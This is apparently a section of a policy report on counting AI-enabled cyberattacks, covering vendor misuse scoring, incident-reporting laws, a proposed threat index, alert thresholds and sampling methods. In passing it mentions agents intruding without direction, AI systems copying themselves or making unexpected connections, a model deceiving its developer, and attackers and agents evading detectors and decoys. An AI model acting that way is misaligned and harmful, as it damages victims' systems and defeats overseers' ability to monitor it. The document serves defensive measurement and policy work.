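The makers of closed models can see attacks from the attacker's side. Anthropic sorts the misuse it detects by ATT&CK technique and gives each offender a risk score, called ARiES. The score combines the threat the person poses, how much Claude contributed to the harm they requested, and the actual or potential impact. It covers only activity on Anthropic's services and relies partly on automated detectors, so attackers who use another company's model or fool the detectors don't get a score.

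No company sees a whole attack. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes three groups that each see part of one. If an agent broke into the parts supplier, the model's maker might see someone asking for help with an attack, but not whether the attack worked. A network security company might see strange traffic between the supplier's machines, but not the requests to the model. Security software on an employee's laptop might record which files the intruder opened, but not whether the intruder was an agent.

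Connecting the three records would require the companies to share times, addresses and account details and to describe events in compatible terms, which they seldom do. The first record may not exist for an open-weight model, because its maker sees almost nothing of how people use it once they can run it themselves.

### What the law requires people to report

Voluntary reports depend on who feels like making them, so a legal duty could improve the incident count a great deal. The main rules differ in who must report and what counts as an incident:

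| Rule | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure firms: serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | Awaiting White House approval |
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors: significant incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | In force |
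| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products: flaws under active exploitation | 24 hours for a first warning | Applies from 11 September 2026 |
| EU: AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies from August 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
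| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers of such models: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) matters most for counting cyberattacks in the United States. CISA proposed a rule to implement it in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still at the White House on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA in the meantime. The requirement to report ransom payments would provide the figure needed for the bottleneck argument.

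The text of the final CIRCIA rule is not yet public. Companies have objected to the range of firms it would cover, the events that would trigger a report, and its overlap with other rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. As an example of the overlap, Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) says one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

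The new rule will also make the American figures harder to interpret at first. If firms report 20% of their incidents voluntarily and 80% once the law requires it, the count will quadruple even if the number of attacks stays the same. CISA could allow for this by publishing a separate series for organisations that reported regularly before the rule took effect. The EU faces the same problem with its new duty to report exploited flaws. Its cybersecurity agency believes that AI is shortening the time to exploit, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). The new reports should eventually show whether the agency is right, but the first year of data can't show a trend.

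Incident reports under the AI laws in California and New York will add little to the count of ordinary intrusions. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on that scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent's theft of the parts supplier's customer list would almost certainly fit none of these categories. The laws are therefore a poor source for the last indicator in the table, intrusions by agents that nobody directed to attack, unless the damage is enormous.

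American companies also share information voluntarily under a 2015 law that shields them from some of the legal risks of sharing. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure companies' trade associations asked Congress in November to renew the law for another ten years. If it lapsed, companies might share less, and a fall in reported attacks would then be partly due to reduced reporting.

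### Proposals for an index and for warning signs

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, has proposed the broadest set of indicators. Its AI-Cyber Threat Index would combine five sources: misuse that AI companies detect, the behaviour of malicious software and attackers' infrastructure, data on exploited vulnerabilities, prices on criminal markets, and anonymised incident records from sectors such as health care. The Forum planned to release the first edition at its meeting on 10–11 November 2026 and update the index every year.

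It argues that governments have learned a lot about what models can do in tests and much less about what attackers do with them. It considers AI use so common that policymakers should assume it and ask how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities and what harm results, not how often attackers use it. INTERPOL's contribution to the Forum's paper makes a similar point about crime, where AI may be only one part of a larger scheme.

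Agencies should track both the number of attacks and AI's share of them. The share alone can mislead, because a gang that switches to AI tools raises it without adding an attack. But the harm that AI adds is very hard to estimate without knowing how often attackers use it. The index relies on data that its partners already publish or choose to contribute. Combining five biased sources doesn't remove the biases, particularly if most of the partners sell security products or AI.

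*Signals in the Noise* (2026) concerns agents that nobody controls. It recommends watching public internet records, such as domain lookups and security certificates, for signs that an AI system is making unexpected connections or copying itself. These signs would also help to check what AI companies disclose. But domain records would show nothing unusual if an agent logged in to a customer's system with a password from an old email. The paper also calls for compulsory reporting of AI incidents, modelled on aviation and nuclear safety, and for monitors who are independent of the companies.

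*GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) recommends that governments set up permanent teams to test the best models directly, instead of spending billions on building their own. It warns that fewer and fewer people will be skilled enough to judge these models. The paper is also an example of how quickly a one-off assessment goes out of date. In November 2025, it stated that AI could not yet conduct full cyber operations autonomously. About a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

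The *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, from Oxford's GCSCC, assesses how well prepared a country is in ten areas. It drew on more than 200 experts and trials in three countries. The metric doesn't measure attacks, but readiness could help explain why the same tools do more damage in one country than in another.

Governments have also discussed sharing warnings with each other. President Emmanuel Macron said that participants at talks in Paris backed independent public assessments of advanced models and faster alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

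### When a change should trigger action

The best-known thresholds, such as the one for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, concern capability. Nobody seems to have published a threshold for attack rates, such as the number of incidents per month at which a government should move staff or issue an emergency order.

Agencies can use ordinary statistics as a starting point for deciding how large a rise in reports should trigger an alert. If an agency normally receives 150 reports a month and they arrive independently, the count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12, the square root of 150. A trigger set two standard deviations above the average, at about 175, would give a false alarm roughly once every four years. But if the agency set triggers this way for all ten indicators, at least one would give a false alarm in about one month out of five.

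If the agency acts only when the same indicator stays above its trigger for two months in a row, it will have almost no false alarms, but it will respond a month later. AI agents can do a lot of damage in that time, so the agency might require only one month above the trigger for steps that take few resources, and two months for steps that take many.

Reports don't arrive independently. One break-in at a cloud provider can produce hundreds of them, so a trigger set at 175 reports would go off constantly. The agency should count break-ins instead of reports, and set the trigger using the variation it has seen over several years.

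### Deciding what to write down

All these counts depend on definitions, and the Paris Peace Forum found no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related. It cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that operations by AI-enabled attackers rose by about 89% in 2025. Part of that increase came from state-backed groups that had started using AI in work they already did, so the figure does not mean that AI caused 89% more attacks.

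The terms used in alerts can also change. Skinner reports that someone who searched the FBI's alerts for "artificial intelligence" could miss the December warning because an executive order had changed the term.

CISA introduced an improved reporting form on 9 November. The agency uses it to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and to describe the attacker's actions in ATT&CK terms. CISA hopes this will help it connect incidents that look separate. None of the new questions Mascellino describes is about AI.

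A useful record would need only a few more entries:

- one number for each break-in, however many organisations report it
- separate dates for the intrusion and its discovery
- the role of AI: none found, help for a human attacker, an agent with human direction, an agent working alone, or not examined
- the evidence for that answer
- whether anyone intended the intrusion

The "not examined" category is important because the estimated share of attacks by agents depends on how an agency counts the incidents it did not examine. Suppose an agency records 1,800 incidents in a year. Investigators check the 300 most suspicious and find signs of an agent in 120 of them. If the agency treats the other 1,500 as human attacks, agents account for about 7% of the total. If it assumes that those 1,500 are like the 300, agents account for 40%. The true figure is probably in between, but the agency cannot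 determine it from these checks.

### A sample that can give a real rate

The agency would do better to choose 200 of the 1,800 incidents at random and examine all of them thoroughly. If it finds agents in 30, their estimated share is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 20%, or 180 to 360 of the year's incidents.

Investigators also make mistakes. If they recognise 60% of agents and wrongly blame agents for 2% of other incidents, then

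**true share = (15% − 2%) / (60% − 2%) ≈ 22%**

and the interval becomes roughly 14 to 31%. The agency can measure the two error rates. It could pay testers to break into organisations that have agreed to it, some using agents and some working by hand, and mix the evidence in with real cases. The investigators wouldn't know which was which.

Repeating the exercise every year with the same definitions would show whether the share was rising. The agency could also apply the definitions to stored evidence from 2024 to get a baseline from before agents spread. This evidence may be incomplete, since many companies delete their logs within months.

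The sample covers only incidents that reached the agency. A second list can help estimate the rest. Suppose the agency knows of 400 incidents in an industry, insurers know of 300, and 60 are on both lists. The agency then knows of one in five of the insurers' incidents. If the lists are independent, it also knows of about one in five incidents overall, so there were about 2,000 in all. The lists probably aren't independent, because a firm that tells its insurer may also be more likely to tell the government. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

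Neither list includes intrusions that nobody noticed. To find those, the agency would have to choose organisations at random and search their systems for intruders. If it searched 1,000 firms and found intruders in 20, the rate would be 2%, with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1%. A second survey of the same size would probably detect a doubling of that rate. To detect a 25% increase reliably, each survey would need about 14,000 firms.

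Some firms would also refuse to take part. If half of all firms refuse, and intruders are in 6% of those but only 2% of the rest, the true rate is 4% but the survey would find 2%. Free repairs might persuade more firms to take part. A small annual survey would still provide an estimate that doesn't depend on victims noticing the attack, which no existing count provides.

### Privacy, secrecy and self-interest

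Scanning a country's computers makes some people uneasy, especially when an intelligence agency does it. In 2022, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, tried to address this by writing that the NCSC was not looking for vulnerabilities for "some other, nefarious purpose" and would explain its scans as they became more complex. The NCSC stores whatever a system sends back, along with the time and the internet address, according to the security company Salus Cyber.

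Looking for accidental intrusions by everyday agents would invade privacy far more, because someone would have to search records of ordinary work, including customers' emails, contracts and medical files. AI companies could run the search themselves and publish only totals, while an outside auditor checked the method on a small sample. Fewer people would then see private material, but customers would still have to trust the company and the auditor.

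Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep some things secret, but those reasons don't apply to a monthly total with no names in it. If agencies reveal how they learned of a campaign, the attackers may change their methods, and a public list of exposed systems would help criminals find targets. If CISA had given a number for the AI-assisted attacks it called "numerous", attackers would have learned almost nothing, and everyone else would have known whether to expect ten such attacks or a thousand.

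An AI company may benefit when people think its models are powerful, but it risks lawsuits when they cause harm. A company that never searches for intrusions by its own agents has none to report, so a rise in reported intrusions may only mean that companies have become more honest. *Signals in the Noise* advises researchers to judge AI companies' statements as critically as those of any other source.

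Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring every company to run the same search and to publish how many tasks it examined and how many intrusions it found, since both numbers are needed to calculate a rate.

### Attackers who adapt

Criminals read official warnings, and once they change the labels their tools send, a count of visits labelled "artex" could fall to zero while ARTEX attacks continued. If AI companies catch more misuse, attackers have more reason to move to open-weight models. The companies' misuse counts would then fall because the companies could no longer see those attackers.

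Agencies can correct for some of this by testing their instruments. Suppose decoys record 1,000 separate attackers one year and 600 the next, but laboratory tests with the latest attack frameworks show that agents now avoid half of the decoys, up from none the year before. The real number of attackers would then have risen to about 1,200. The agency would have to repeat such tests every few months, and keep some decoys secret and unlike the rest.

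Measures of harm are harder for attackers to evade than signs of a particular tool. A gang can easily rename its software, but it can't collect a ransom without the victim knowing. It can still pressure the victim to hide the payment, which is one reason to legally require victims to report it.
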